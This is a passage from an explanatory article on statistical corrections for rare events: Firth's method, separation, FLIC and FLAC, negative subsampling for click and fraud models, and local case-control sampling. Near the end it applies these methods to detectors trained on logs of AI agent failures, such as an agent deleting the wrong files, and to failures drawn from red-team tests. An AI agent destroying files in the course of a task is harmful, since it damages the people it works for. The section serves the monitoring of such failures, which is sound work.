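where L is the ordinary likelihood and |I| is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients.

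If the model has only an intercept, the information is nP(1 − P). With k events among n observations, the penalised likelihood is therefore proportional to

P^(k + ½) × (1 − P)^(n − k + ½)

This is the likelihood for data with an extra half event and an extra half non-event, and its maximum is at (k + ½)/(n + 1). With 10 events among 1,000 observations, the intercept rises by 0.048, from −4.60 to −4.55, which is almost exactly the bias given by King and Zeng's formula. They compared the two methods and found that the answers almost always differed by less than half a percent.

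Firth's method adds one half to each of the four cells in a two-by-two table, because each of the table's two groups has its own probability. In Doll and Hill's table, where only two of the lung cancer patients were non-smokers, the change would lower the odds ratio for smoking from 14.0 to 11.4.

The biostatistician Georg Heinze uses a smaller table to show that adding one half to each cell makes the average prediction too high. Of 50 people, 5 are exposed and 45 are not, and one person in each group has the outcome. The odds ratio is (1 × 44)/(1 × 4), or 11. Adding the halves reduces it to (1.5 × 44.5)/(1.5 × 4.5), or 9.89. But the table now contains 3 events among 52 people instead of 2 among 50, so the event rate rises from 4% to 5.8%. The average prediction for the original 50 people rises to 5.4%.

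Firth's method can also move an odds ratio away from 1. In an example from the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, 1 of 6 exposed people and 31 of 346 unexposed people have the outcome, an odds ratio of 2.03. Firth's method changes it to 2.73. The method here adds 0.5 to each of the four counts, which moves both groups' risks towards 50%. Because the exposed group is so small, its risk rises from 16.7% to 21.4%, while the risk in the unexposed group barely changes.

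In larger models, the method is equivalent to adding two partial copies of each person to the data, one with the outcome and one without. Each copy is weighted by half the person's leverage, a measure of how strongly that person's outcome affects their own fitted value. The leverages add up to the number of coefficients, so a model with ten covariates and an intercept gains 5.5 events and 5.5 non-events. If the original data had 25 events among 500 people, the event rate rises from 5% to 5.97%, an increase of 19%. Puhr and colleagues found an average prediction 19% too high in such a scenario. The probabilities King and Zeng recommend exceed the observed rate by exactly twice as much when calculated from Firth's estimates, which explains the 39%.

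### Separation

Small samples can also produce infinite estimates. If the two non-smoking lung cancer patients in Doll and Hill's study had smoked, every case would have been a smoker and the odds ratio would have been infinite. This problem is called separation, and it occurs when the covariates divide cases from non-cases perfectly or almost perfectly. In this example, Firth's method would have given an odds ratio of 57.

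Heinze and Schemper (2002), in *A Solution to the Problem of Separation in Logistic Regression*, showed that Firth's method solves the problem. One of their examples was a study of 79 women with endometrial cancer, which asked what distinguished high-grade tumours from low-grade ones. Neovascularisation, the growth of new blood vessels, was present in some of the high-grade tumours and in none of the low-grade ones:

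| | High grade | Low grade |
|---|---|---|
| Neovascularisation | 13 | 0 |
| No neovascularisation | 17 | 49 |

Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate here, because a larger slope always fits slightly better. If the model gives each of the 13 women a 99% probability of a high-grade tumour, the probability of their 13 results is 0.88. At 99.9%, it is 0.987.

Software may still stop at a large number and report it as the estimate. *Laplace Power-expected-posterior priors for generalized linear models with applications to logistic regression* (2021) reports a maximum likelihood slope of 18.19 for these data, with an interval from −69 to 506. That slope would imply an odds ratio of about 79 million. A very large coefficient with a very large standard error is therefore a warning sign.

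Firth's method gives an odds ratio of (13.5 × 49.5)/(0.5 × 17.5), or 76. *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and colleagues, 2020) reports an interval from about 9 to 10,000. Adjusting for endometrial thickness and uterine artery blood flow lowers the odds ratio to 19, with an interval from 1.8 to about 2,600. The data therefore provide good evidence of an association but very little evidence about how strong it could be.

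The usual confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, would give 0.9 to 390 for the adjusted odds ratio, which includes 1. But a symmetric interval fits badly under separation, because the likelihood falls steeply on one side of its maximum and slowly on the other. Heinze and Schemper recommend profile likelihood intervals, which contain the slopes that fit the data nearly as well as the best one.

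Dropping the covariate would also make the estimates finite, but it would discard one of the strongest predictors. Rigon and Aliverti (2022), in *Conjugate priors and bias reduction for logistic regression models*, call dropping it entirely inappropriate, since the other coefficients would no longer be adjusted for that covariate. They credit Ioannis Kosmidis and Firth with proving that Firth's estimates are always finite.

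However, the finite value depends on the penalty. Rigon and Aliverti compare four methods on the endometrial data, and the adjusted odds ratio for neovascularisation ranges from 19 with Firth's method to 48 with a method designed to make the estimate equally likely to be too high or too low. These differences are small compared with the width of the interval, but they are a reason to quote the interval with any single figure.

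Exact logistic regression is an older alternative that counts possible rearrangements of the data instead of using large-sample approximations. In very small samples, Allison trusts its p-values more than those from Firth's method. But it needs a lot of computer memory, and the University of Notre Dame's *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression* says it works only with fewer than about 200 observations.

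### Restoring the average prediction

Firth's method improves the slopes but inflates the average prediction. Puhr and colleagues proposed two ways to avoid this. One, FLIC (Firth-type logistic regression with intercept correction), keeps Firth's slopes and re-estimates only the intercept by ordinary maximum likelihood, so that the predictions add up to the observed number of events.

FLAC (Firth-type logistic regression with added covariate) keeps the partial copies but adds a covariate that marks them as artificial. The copies then have their own intercept, so their 50% event rate no longer raises the predictions for real people. Adding the covariate also changes the slopes.

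Puhr and colleagues illustrate both methods with 100 unexposed people, of whom 5 have the outcome, and 5 exposed people, of whom 1 does:

| Method | Predicted risk, unexposed | Predicted risk, exposed | Average prediction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5.0% | 20.0% | 5.7% | 4.8 |
| Firth | 5.4% | 25.0% | 6.4% | 5.8 |
| FLIC | 4.9% | 22.8% | 5.7% | 5.8 |
| FLAC | 5.2% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 3.7 |

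In their simulations, FLIC and FLAC predicted individual risks at least as accurately as Firth's method in every scenario. FLAC reduced the root mean squared error by up to 23% and FLIC by up to 16%. Firth's slopes, which FLIC keeps, were the least biased in 28 of the 36 scenarios where the covariates had any effect. FLIC is therefore a sensible default for someone who wants both odds ratios and predictions, and FLAC may be better if predictions matter more.

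Both methods match the average prediction to the event rate in the sample, so a researcher who sampled by outcome still has to correct for the sampling, for example by subtracting the usual constant from the intercept.

With either method, a model may still predict non-events much better than events. The University of Oslo talk abstract *On biases of (penalized) logistic regression when predicting rare events* calls this imbalance "rare events bias". The abstract explains that Firth's correction cannot remove it because the problem is different from the small-sample bias in the coefficients.

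### Other penalties

In Bayesian terms, Firth's penalty is a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different coefficients are before seeing the data. Its form depends on the covariates in the dataset, so it is hard to say what it implies about any one odds ratio. Greenland and Mohammad Mansournia prefer a prior called log-F(1,1), which applies to each slope separately and not to the intercept. This prior is very weak, assigning a 95% probability to odds ratios between 1/648 and 648.

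To apply this prior, a researcher adds half an event and half a non-event to the data for each covariate, with that covariate set to 1 and everything else, including the intercept, set to 0. In Greenland's example, the prior moves the odds ratio towards 1, from 2.03 to 1.71, whereas Firth's method moves it to 2.73. Because the prior does not apply to the intercept, the average prediction still equals the observed event rate.

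Andrew Gelman and colleagues recommend a Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. For a yes-or-no covariate, their version gives a 50% chance that the odds ratio is between 1/12 and 12. Their prior for the intercept is much weaker and barely affects the average prediction.

Puhr and colleagues compared these methods on 440 heart surgery patients, of whom 16 had complications where the surgeons had connected the heart-lung machine. Complications affected 8 of the 90 patients with conventional access to the blood vessels and 8 of the 350 whose surgeons used a closure device. The model adjusts for four other characteristics:

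| Method | Odds ratio, conventional access against device | Excess in average predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5.7 | 0% |
| Firth | 5.4 | 15% |
| FLIC | 5.4 | 0% |
| FLAC | 4.9 | 0% |
| Log-F(1,1) | 5.0 | 0% |
| Cauchy | 4.9 | 0.3% |
| Ridge | 3.1 | 0% |

The probabilities King and Zeng recommended overstated the average risk by 30%. Apart from ridge regression, the methods give odds ratios that differ little compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, since the interval from Firth's method runs from 1.9 to 16.

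Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared slopes, and the researcher must choose the strength of the penalty. It gave the most accurate individual predictions in nearly all of Puhr and colleagues' simulations, but its confidence intervals were unreliable.

Separation makes it harder to choose the penalty's strength. Researchers often choose it by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and tests its predictions on the rest. But a covariate that separates the outcomes seems to predict them perfectly, so cross-validation may lead to little or no penalty. When Šinkovec and colleagues fitted the endometrial data with neovascularisation as the only covariate, one common version of cross-validation gave no penalty, which left the odds ratio infinite. Another gave a penalty so weak that the odds ratio was about 1,800.

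They proposed choosing the penalty's strength by the estimated error in the coefficients instead, which always produces some penalty. In simulated samples of 80 observations, this did better than Firth's method in the scenarios where Firth's method performed worst. With 200 or 500 observations, Firth's method was more accurate, and it needs no tuning.

### A falling estimate in Melbourne

When events are rare, researchers may suspect rare-events bias even if the problem has another cause. In *When Bayes goes bad*, Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) investigated a survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Melbourne in late 2020. Of 4,799 blood samples from donors, 77 tested positive. The statisticians used a Bayesian logistic regression to adjust for differences between the donors and the city's population, and the estimated prevalence fell each time they added another covariate.

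Adjustment should change an estimate if the sample is unrepresentative. But the model's estimate for the donors themselves also fell, when it should have stayed close to their test results, so that fall was an error in the model.

Kuh and colleagues simulated surveys with a true prevalence of 1% to find out whether rare-events bias was responsible. As they added covariates, the downward bias in the intercept grew, especially in samples of 400. The estimated prevalence did not change, because errors in the other coefficients offset the error in the intercept. When they refitted the Melbourne data without allowing for errors in the antibody test, the downward trend disappeared.

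This happened because the model estimated prevalence together with the test's specificity, the share of people without antibodies who correctly test negative. The priors for the individual coefficients were weak, but their combined influence grew as the model gained covariates. This changed the estimated specificity, which lowered the estimated prevalence.

When few people have antibodies, a small change in a test's specificity can greatly change the estimated prevalence. The test detected 97 of 102 known infections and gave 3 false positives in 800 samples from before the pandemic, a specificity of 99.6%. With 1.6% of donors testing positive, these figures imply a prevalence of 1.3%. If the specificity were 99.0%, most of the positive results would be false, and the prevalence would be only 0.6%. Three false positives are too few to rule out a specificity of 99.0%, since the 95% interval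 for the false positive rate runs from about 0.1% to 1.1%.

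## Advertising clicks and card fraud: discarding most of the negatives

King and Zeng discarded peaceful country pairs to avoid measuring new variables on them. Companies that predict clicks on adverts or fraud on payment cards have already recorded every variable for every unit, but they want to reduce the storage and computation that so much data requires. They therefore keep every positive (the machine-learning term for a case) and a random fraction w of the negatives.

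Suppose a website shows a million adverts and gets 10,000 clicks. Keeping 2.5% of the 990,000 negatives leaves 34,750 adverts, of which 29% are clicks. For a feature with little effect, the variance of the slope is only 39% higher than with the full data, by the m/(m + 1) rule. A random sample of the same size would contain about 350 clicks, and the variance would be 29 times as large as with the full data.

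### Restoring the probabilities

A model fitted to the reduced data predicts far too many clicks. If p is its prediction for an advert, the corrected probability is

q = p / [p + (1 − p)/w]

This multiplies the odds by w, so for logistic regression it is the same as the intercept correction from the Singapore study. A prediction of 0.2 has odds of 0.25. With w = 0.025, the corrected odds are 0.00625, a probability of about 0.006.

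The correction does not change how the adverts rank by probability of a click, but it can change which one the website should show. Suppose the uncorrected predictions for two adverts are 0.2 and 0.5, and the first advertiser offers three times as much per click. With the uncorrected probabilities, the first advert appears to be worth more (3 × 0.2 = 0.6, compared with 0.5). The corrected probabilities are 0.0062 and 0.0244, so the second advert is worth more (0.0244, compared with 3 × 0.0062 = 0.0186).

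*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (He et al., 2014) described a system for a site with over 750 million daily users. The system combined decision trees with logistic regression and performed over 3% better than either method alone. The researchers tried several values of w, got the best predictions with 0.025, and corrected them with the formula above.

Google used weights instead. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) described a logistic regression with billions of coefficients that predicted clicks on search adverts. Google sampled whole searches, because a search usually shows several adverts and much of the feature computation depends only on the search phrase. It kept every search with at least one click and a fraction r of the others, and gave each advert from an unclicked search a weight of 1/r. Accuracy changed very little even when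 r was quite small.

The formula would have been wrong for this design, because Google kept every unclicked advert that appeared beside a clicked one. Suppose 10,000 searches show four adverts each and 400 of them get one click, so the true click rate is 1%. If a tenth of the searches without clicks are kept (r = 0.1), the sample contains 400 clicks and 5,040 unclicked adverts, 1,200 of them from searches with a click. The formula with w = 0.1 would give an average click rate of about 0.8%. Weighting only the adverts from searches without clicks by 10 gives the correct total of 1,200 + 10 × 3,840 = 39,600 unclicked adverts.

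Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues derived the same formula for fraud detection in 2015. Their card data had 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions. Balancing the two classes means keeping only 0.17% of the legitimate transactions, and the correction then turns a prediction of 50% into 0.17%. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) report in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* that Dal Pozzolo's team showed the correction worked for three machine-learning methods, including random forests. Later results for random forests have been less favourable.

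### Rebalancing as a way to improve predictions

Many researchers discard negatives or duplicate positives because they expect balanced data to produce a better model. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten clinical datasets with over 600,000 patients. They trained each model on the original data and on three versions, each balanced by a different method: discarding negatives at random, duplicating positives at random, and SMOTE, which creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones.

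Balancing did not improve the ranking of patients. The median change in AUC was −0.002 with duplication, −0.004 with discarding and −0.01 with SMOTE. But the predicted risks became much less accurate. For undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of people had, a model built from decision trees had an AUC of 0.83 with or without discarding, but discarding raised its mean squared error from 0.027 to 0.184.

Most of this damage may be the constant that the sampling added. The calibration intercept measures how far predictions are from the observed risks on the log-odds scale, and it is negative when they are too high. If balancing only shifts the log-odds, the intercept should fall by the logarithm of the number of negatives per positive. For these six models it does, almost exactly:

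| Outcome and model | Expected fall | Intercept, original data | Intercept, negatives discarded | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in Pima women, logistic regression | 0.62 | 0.03 | −0.63 | 0.66 |
| Raised ketones, logistic regression | 1.29 | −0.09 | −1.38 | 1.29 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | 1.74 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | 2.17 |
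| Death in intensive care, boosted trees | 3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | 3.11 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | 3.22 |

The formula would have removed nearly all of this error, but it would not have helped every model. When boosted trees predicted low blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, the intercept fell by 0.90 instead of the expected 2.24. SMOTE also caused errors that no constant can correct. With one automated modelling tool, SMOTE lowered the AUC for undiagnosed diabetes from 0.84 to 0.73 and made the predictions far too extreme. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard recalibration could not fully correct models trained on balanced data.

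The results give no reason to balance data that a computer can handle in full. A researcher who wants to catch more positives can lower the threshold for acting on a prediction. In the diabetes data, a 50% threshold on the balanced scale is equivalent to a 4% threshold on the original scale. By contrast, researchers who discard negatives to save computing are only trying to lose as little accuracy as possible.

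### What the formula assumes of the model

The formula gives correct probabilities if the researcher discarded negatives at random and the model predicts correct probabilities for the reduced data. In logistic regression with an intercept, the average predicted probability matches the share of positives in the reduced data. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, isn't guaranteed to match that share on new data.

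Phelps and colleagues predicted wildfires in part of Alberta. Each unit of data was a 10 km square on one day, and fires occurred in 0.06% of units. They fitted random forests with w between 0.01 and 0.10 and varied the number of features available at each split. Neither choice should affect the predicted total number of fires, but after correction with the formula, the largest total was more than 40% above the smallest.

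One reason is that, with w = 0.03, the formula multiplies a prediction near zero by about 0.03 but leaves a prediction very close to 1 almost unchanged. It also turns small errors near 1, which hardly matter in the balanced data, into large ones. In a simulation, two forests had almost identical average predictions before correction, but their highest individual predictions were 0.984 and 0.952. Correction reduced these to 0.649 and 0.373, and the averages then differed by 4.9%.

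Trees' predictions can also be wrong on average. In some of the simulations, single trees grown until they fitted their training data perfectly overpredicted the rarer class by up to 23%. With other datasets and software, trees underpredicted it, so no fixed adjustment would work. Phelps and colleagues expect better results from methods that learn the correction from data, though they did not test this. McMahan and colleagues had used one such method, which fits a rising curve from predicted click rates to observed ones. This method needs data with the original mix of positives and negatives, or weights that restore the mix.

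The base rate can also change after training. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, discusses lenders who can estimate how many current borrowers will default but do not yet know which ones. If the default rate rises from 2% to 4%, the usual correction multiplies everyone's odds by 2.04, so a risk of 60% becomes 75%. This is right if the proportions of defaulters and other borrowers have changed but the characteristics of each group have not. Random deletion of negatives satisfies that condition by design, but a recession or a new kind of fraud may not. Many different adjustments produce the same new average, so matching it is not enough to identify the right correction.

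### Local case-control sampling

Keeping the same fraction of all negatives wastes space on those that any model would get right. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, proposed keeping mainly the surprising units, both positive and negative. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit a rough logistic regression, called the pilot, or take an existing one such as yesterday's model.
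2. Keep each unit with a probability equal to the pilot's error on it. If the pilot gives a probability p̃, this is 1 − p̃ for a positive and p̃ for a negative.
3. Fit an ordinary logistic regression to the units kept.
4. Add the pilot's intercept and slopes to the fitted ones.

Suppose a pilot for card fraud has an intercept of −5 and a slope of 2 for each warning sign, such as a purchase at an unusual hour. It treats three transactions as follows:

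| Warning signs | Outcome | Pilot's log-odds | Pilot's probability of fraud | Chance of keeping the transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Legitimate | −5 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | Legitimate | −1 | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 1 | Fraud | −3 | 4.7% | 95.3% |

The second transaction is 40 times as likely to stay in the sample as the first, although both are legitimate. If the regression on the remaining transactions has an intercept of 0.1 and a slope of −0.2, the final estimates are −4.9 and 1.8.

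Adding the pilot back works for the same reason as the intercept correction. At each x, the sampling keeps a fraction 1 − p̃ of the positives and p̃ of the negatives. This adds log[(1 − p̃)/p̃], the negative of the pilot's log-odds, to the true log-odds. The subsample's log-odds are therefore the true log-odds minus the pilot's.

For example, take 10,000 transactions with two warning signs, and suppose the pilot predicts that 26.9% are fraudulent but 30% actually are. The algorithm keeps about 2,193 of the 3,000 frauds and 1,883 of the 7,000 legitimate transactions. The log-odds of fraud in the subsample are log(2,193/1,883), or 0.15. Adding the pilot's log-odds of −1 gives −0.85, which corresponds to a fraud rate of 30%.

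If the model is correct and the pilot is accurate and independent of the data, the variance of the estimates is exactly twice that from the full data, however small the subsample is. In the full data, a unit with probability P contributes to the precision in proportion to P(1 − P). The algorithm keeps that unit with probability P(1 − P) + (1 − P)P, or 2P(1 − P). In the subsample its outcome is close to a coin toss, so it contributes ½ × ½, or ¼. Its average contribution is therefore 2P(1 − P)/4, half of what it contributes in the full data.

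A researcher with more computing power can multiply all the sampling probabilities by a constant c and give extra weight to units whose probability would exceed 1. The variance is then at most 1 + 1/c times the variance from the full data. With c = 5, the variance is at most 20% higher. The subsample is about three times as large as with c = 1 when most outcomes are easy to predict.

The amount of data that local case-control sampling saves depends on how predictable the outcomes are, so it can help even when positives are common. Fithian and Hastie tested it on 350,000 web pages, of which about 60% were spam. Ordinary case-control sampling has no advantage over random sampling on such data. In theory, it would give estimates with five times the variance of those from the full data, and local case-control sampling would give twice the variance using the same total number of pages, including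 those for the pilot. The actual variances were somewhat higher for both methods.

### When the pilot or the model is wrong

Fithian and Hastie give an invented example in which ordinary case-control sampling reverses a conclusion. Half of a population eats oatmeal, and 10% have a family history of a rare disease. The true log-odds of disease are:

| | No family history | Family history |
|---|---|---|
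| No oatmeal | −5 | −4 |
| Oatmeal | −10 | −1 |

A researcher fits a logistic regression without an interaction term, which forces the estimated effect of oatmeal to be the same for everyone even though the true effect differs. The estimated odds ratio for oatmeal is about 4.0 in the full population and about 0.44 in a sample with equal numbers of cases and controls. People without a family history barely influence the full-population fit because almost none of them get the disease. Sampling by outcome raises everyone's odds of disease in the sample and gives this larger group more influence.

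The local case-control estimate approaches the full-population answer of 4.0 if the pilot estimate does too. Suppose the pilot gives a negative a 20% probability of being a positive. In the full data, that negative exerts a pull of 0.2, the size of its error, on the fitted coefficients. In the subsample, the fit starts from 50% for everyone, so the negative's pull is 0.5, but it is sampled only 20% of the time. Its average pull is therefore 0.1, half what it was. The same halving applies to every unit, so the pulls balance at the same coefficients as in the full data.

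This balance fails if the model is wrong and the pilot estimate stays wrong even in large samples. Fithian and Hastie therefore recommend using a weighted case-control sample for the pilot, because the weighted estimate approaches the full-population fit as the sample grows. The pilot need not be precise; in one simulation, it was fifty times less efficient than the final estimate.

As in Scott's examples, the full-population fit is not always what a researcher wants. Oatmeal's true odds ratio is about 20 for people with a family history and 0.007 for everyone else, so neither 4.0 nor 0.44 is right for either group. Adding the interaction would fix this, but an advertising model may have too many possible interactions to include them all. Fitting the full population at least gets the predicted probabilities right on average.

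### How many negatives are enough

Allison argued that small-sample bias depends on the number of events, not on their share of the data. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved a similar result for precision. As positives become rarer in growing datasets, the variance of the estimates shrinks in proportion to the number of positives. A simulation with one feature shows the effect:

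| Observations | Expected positives | Mean squared error of slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.027 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 160 | 0.007 |

Increasing the number of observations a thousandfold reduced the error only about ninefold, in line with the eightfold rise in positives. Most of the negatives are therefore unnecessary. Wang proved that discarding them does not reduce precision in large samples if the remaining negatives still greatly outnumber the positives.

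With fewer negatives, there is a loss, and its size depends on the correction. For a normally distributed feature with a slope of 1, Wang's formulas give these variances relative to the full data:

| Negatives kept per positive | Intercept correction | Weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

These losses are larger than those given by the m/(m + 1) rule because the feature has an effect here. When positives are rare, local case-control sampling keeps nearly all of them and about as many negatives. Its variance is 2 on the same scale, compared with 3.0 when one negative is sampled at random per positive.

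Duplicating positives increases computation without adding information. If the number of extra copies is random and averages one per positive, duplication also raises the variance of the weighted slopes by 25%.

### Choosing the negatives to keep

Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, combined the two ideas by keeping every positive and sampling the negatives with unequal probabilities. The best probability of keeping a negative is proportional to its predicted chance of being positive, multiplied by a measure of how strongly its features affect the estimates. As in local case-control sampling, the predictions come from a pilot model. The allocation rule from the Wilms tumour study has the same purpose, but the researchers in that study were rationing expert readings.

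If a negative with features x is kept with probability π, the sampling adds log(1/π) to the log-odds at x. When fitting the model, the researcher adds this known amount to the model's log-odds for every unit in the subsample, positive or negative. The amount is 3.9 where π is 2% and 1.6 where π is 20%. Weighting would instead count each of those negatives 50 times and 5 times, respectively, so a few that were unlikely to be kept could dominate the fit. The log-odds correction is at least as precise as weighting, and it also works when a neural network produces the log-odds.

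In simulations with about 400 negatives per positive, keeping 2% of the negatives this way gave nearly the same accuracy as using the full data. The method also lost little accuracy when the researchers deliberately distorted the pilot, whereas local case-control sampling became much less accurate. They also applied the method to more than 300 billion click records from one month.

The sampling probabilities depend awkwardly on the units of measurement. In a simpler version of the rule, two negatives with the same predicted risk get probabilities proportional to √(1 + x²). If x is a distance of 0.1 km for one and 0.9 km for the other, the second is 1.3 times as likely to be kept. In metres, it is 9 times as likely, although the model is the same. A feature with no effect on the outcome could therefore determine which negatives are kept.

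Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-invariant Optimal Sampling for Rare-events Data with Sparse Models*, solve this by choosing sampling probabilities that minimise prediction error, which does not depend on the features' units. They designed the method for sparse models, in which most features have no effect, and use a penalty called the adaptive lasso to set many slopes to exactly zero. In their example, rescaling one feature could make the older rules perform about as badly as uniform sampling.

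Features, like outcomes, can be rare. McMahan and colleagues reported that half the distinct features in some of Google's models appeared only once in billions of training examples. Suppose a feature appears in 100 card transactions, one of them fraudulent. A company that keeps 2.5% of legitimate transactions has an 8% chance of discarding all 99 that have the feature. The feature then appears only in a fraud, and separation makes its estimated slope infinite.

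*Rare-Feature-Adaptive Subsampling for Big Data Regression* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the precision of a rare feature's slope depends on how many units with that feature enter the subsample. If one unit in 1,000 has the feature, at least 36% of uniform subsamples of 1,000 from a dataset of 100,000 will contain none. Keeping every unit with a rare feature prevents this, but those units may fill the whole subsample if there are many such features. Dong and colleagues instead make the chance of selection inversely proportional to how common the feature is, up to a maximum of 1. One version needs no pilot, so it can supply the pilot for other methods. They also give designs that protect both rare outcomes and rare features.

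## AI failures: applying the corrections to enriched datasets

Suppose a company has a log of 1,000,000 transcripts of an AI agent's work, and 500 of them contain a failure, such as deleting the wrong files. The company trains a detector on all 500 failures and on 2,000 successes drawn at random from the other 999,500 transcripts. Failures are 0.05% of the log but 20% of the training data.

The sampling fractions are 1 for failures and 2,000/999,500 for successes. Their ratio is 499.75, so the sampling adds log(499.75), or 6.21, to the log-odds. Dividing the odds by 499.75 gives the risk in the full log:

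| Detector's score | Odds in the training data | Risk in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 16.5% |

For these corrected risks to hold when the detector is in use, the company has to know that:

- the 500 failures are all the failures in the log, or a random sample of them with a known sampling fraction;
- the 2,000 successes are a random sample from the same log, with a known sampling fraction, and really are successes;
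- the detector's scores are correct probabilities for the training mixture, which the random forests in the Alberta wildfire study did not guarantee;
- new transcripts have the same failure rate as the log, and their failures and successes look like the old ones.

The company can draw the successes at random and check the scores on transcripts it held back from training. It is much harder to show that nobody overlooked any failures, or that next month's failures will resemble last month's.

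If only the failure rate changes, the company can rescale the odds again, as lenders do when the default rate rises. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) simulated such changes by resampling five public text datasets. They tested a correction that estimates the new class frequencies from a model's own predictions, without labels. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a list of options, the correction reduced calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, with no clear effect on the other three datasets. Both reductions were small compared with Jev's errors on those two datasets before the frequencies changed, which were 9.5 and 27.9 points. Recalibrating with labelled examples helped far more. None of the datasets concerned agent failures, and a real change, such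 as a new version of the agent, may also bring new kinds of failure.

### Failures found only when flagged

Companies often learn about failures from complaints or automatic alerts. Suppose long tasks double the odds of failure, but users notice 80% of the failures in short tasks and only 20% of those in long ones. The odds ratio in the sample is 2 × 0.2/0.8, or 0.5, so long tasks appear safer. Correcting the intercept does not remove this bias, just as it does not remove the bias from selection into testing in the vaccine studies.

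Failures that nobody flagged are logged as successes. If the log contains another 500 of them, a random sample of 2,000 successes will include one on average, and there is a 37% chance that it will include none. So few mislabeled transcripts hardly affect the training, but checking the sample may not reveal the problem. Even if reviewers read all 2,000 transcripts and find no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate among the logged successes is 0.15%, which would allow for about 1,500 overlooked failures in the log, three times as many as the company knows about.

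### Failures and successes from different sources

A company with few failures of its own might take failures from red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make an agent fail, and successes from ordinary customers. The two groups then come from different populations, which violates the study-base principle from the coffee study, and there is no valid sampling fraction to use in the correction.

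Suppose the word "sandbox" appears in 90% of the test transcripts and 1% of the customer transcripts. The odds ratio between the word and failure is (0.9/0.1)/(0.01/0.99), or 891, even if the word has nothing to do with failure. A detector could separate the two sources almost perfectly and still miss most of the failures in customer transcripts. Adjusting its average prediction to the true base rate would give the right expected number of failures but assign the risk to the wrong transcripts.

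The closest evidence on changing sources comes from research on mass shootings. In *MASH-Bench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) combined four American databases totalling 6,968 incidents. They trained models on three databases at a time to identify the incidents with the most victims from details such as the venue and the attacker's age, then tested them on the fourth. With a fixed threshold for the number of victims, these incidents made up 1.8% to 5.1% of the three smaller databases but only 2 of the 6,162 incidents in the largest, the Gun Violence Archive.

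The best models found 68% to 89% of the most severe incidents in the smaller databases, but only 20% on average in the Archive, where nearly all their predictions of extreme severity were wrong. One model had found none of the Archive's most severe incidents, and it still found none after Sharma and Sharma corrected it using the Archive's true class frequencies.

That test is weaker evidence than it seems, because severe incidents are rarer in the Archive than in the training data. The correction therefore lowers their predicted probabilities and could hardly have helped the model find more of them. The models' poor ranking of incidents is better evidence, because correcting for the base rate does not change how a two-class model ranks them. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to the base rate for a random one, was at most 0.007 in the Archive.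 In the smaller databases, the best values were 0.16 to 0.43.

Missing information was probably the main cause of the failure. The Archive has no data on five of the characteristics, including venue and age, and removing the same five from the smaller databases reduced the share of severe incidents detected there to zero. The results for the smaller databases were also inflated, because 90.5% of the incidents in one exactly matched an entry in another. A detector trained on tests that record every action could fail in the same way on customer logs that omit some actions, although this study did not test one.

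### Sampling with recorded probabilities

Drawing all items from one log, each with a known chance of selection, avoids these problems. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. It estimates prevalence, which they define as the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy. User reports are a poor substitute because people report only some harms, and those who went looking for the content may not report it.

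Each day the software samples items with probability p, which is proportional to an item's views multiplied by a risk score from another model. A small constant in the formula keeps p above zero for every item. A large language model then labels the sampled items as violating the policy (1) or not (0), and the estimated prevalence is

Σ(views × label / p) / Σ(views / p)

This is inverse-probability weighting. The risk score affects which items get labels but is never used as a label, so an outdated score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the scores in a simulation, the interval widened by 63% and the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value.

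In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample to 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times the share from sampling by views alone. But too much enrichment can make estimates less precise. In another simulation, using the score raised the share of violations from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%. Using the fourth power of the score raised the share to 20%, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the score itself, because a few items with tiny selection probabilities received very large weights.

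Pinterest also reuses these labels to compare versions of its service. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, divide the risk scores into bands and estimate the prevalence in each band once, for the whole site. For each version, they then average these prevalences, weighting each band by its share of that version's views. In about 300 audits, the method's 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time. This is a good result, since the direct estimates also have sampling error.

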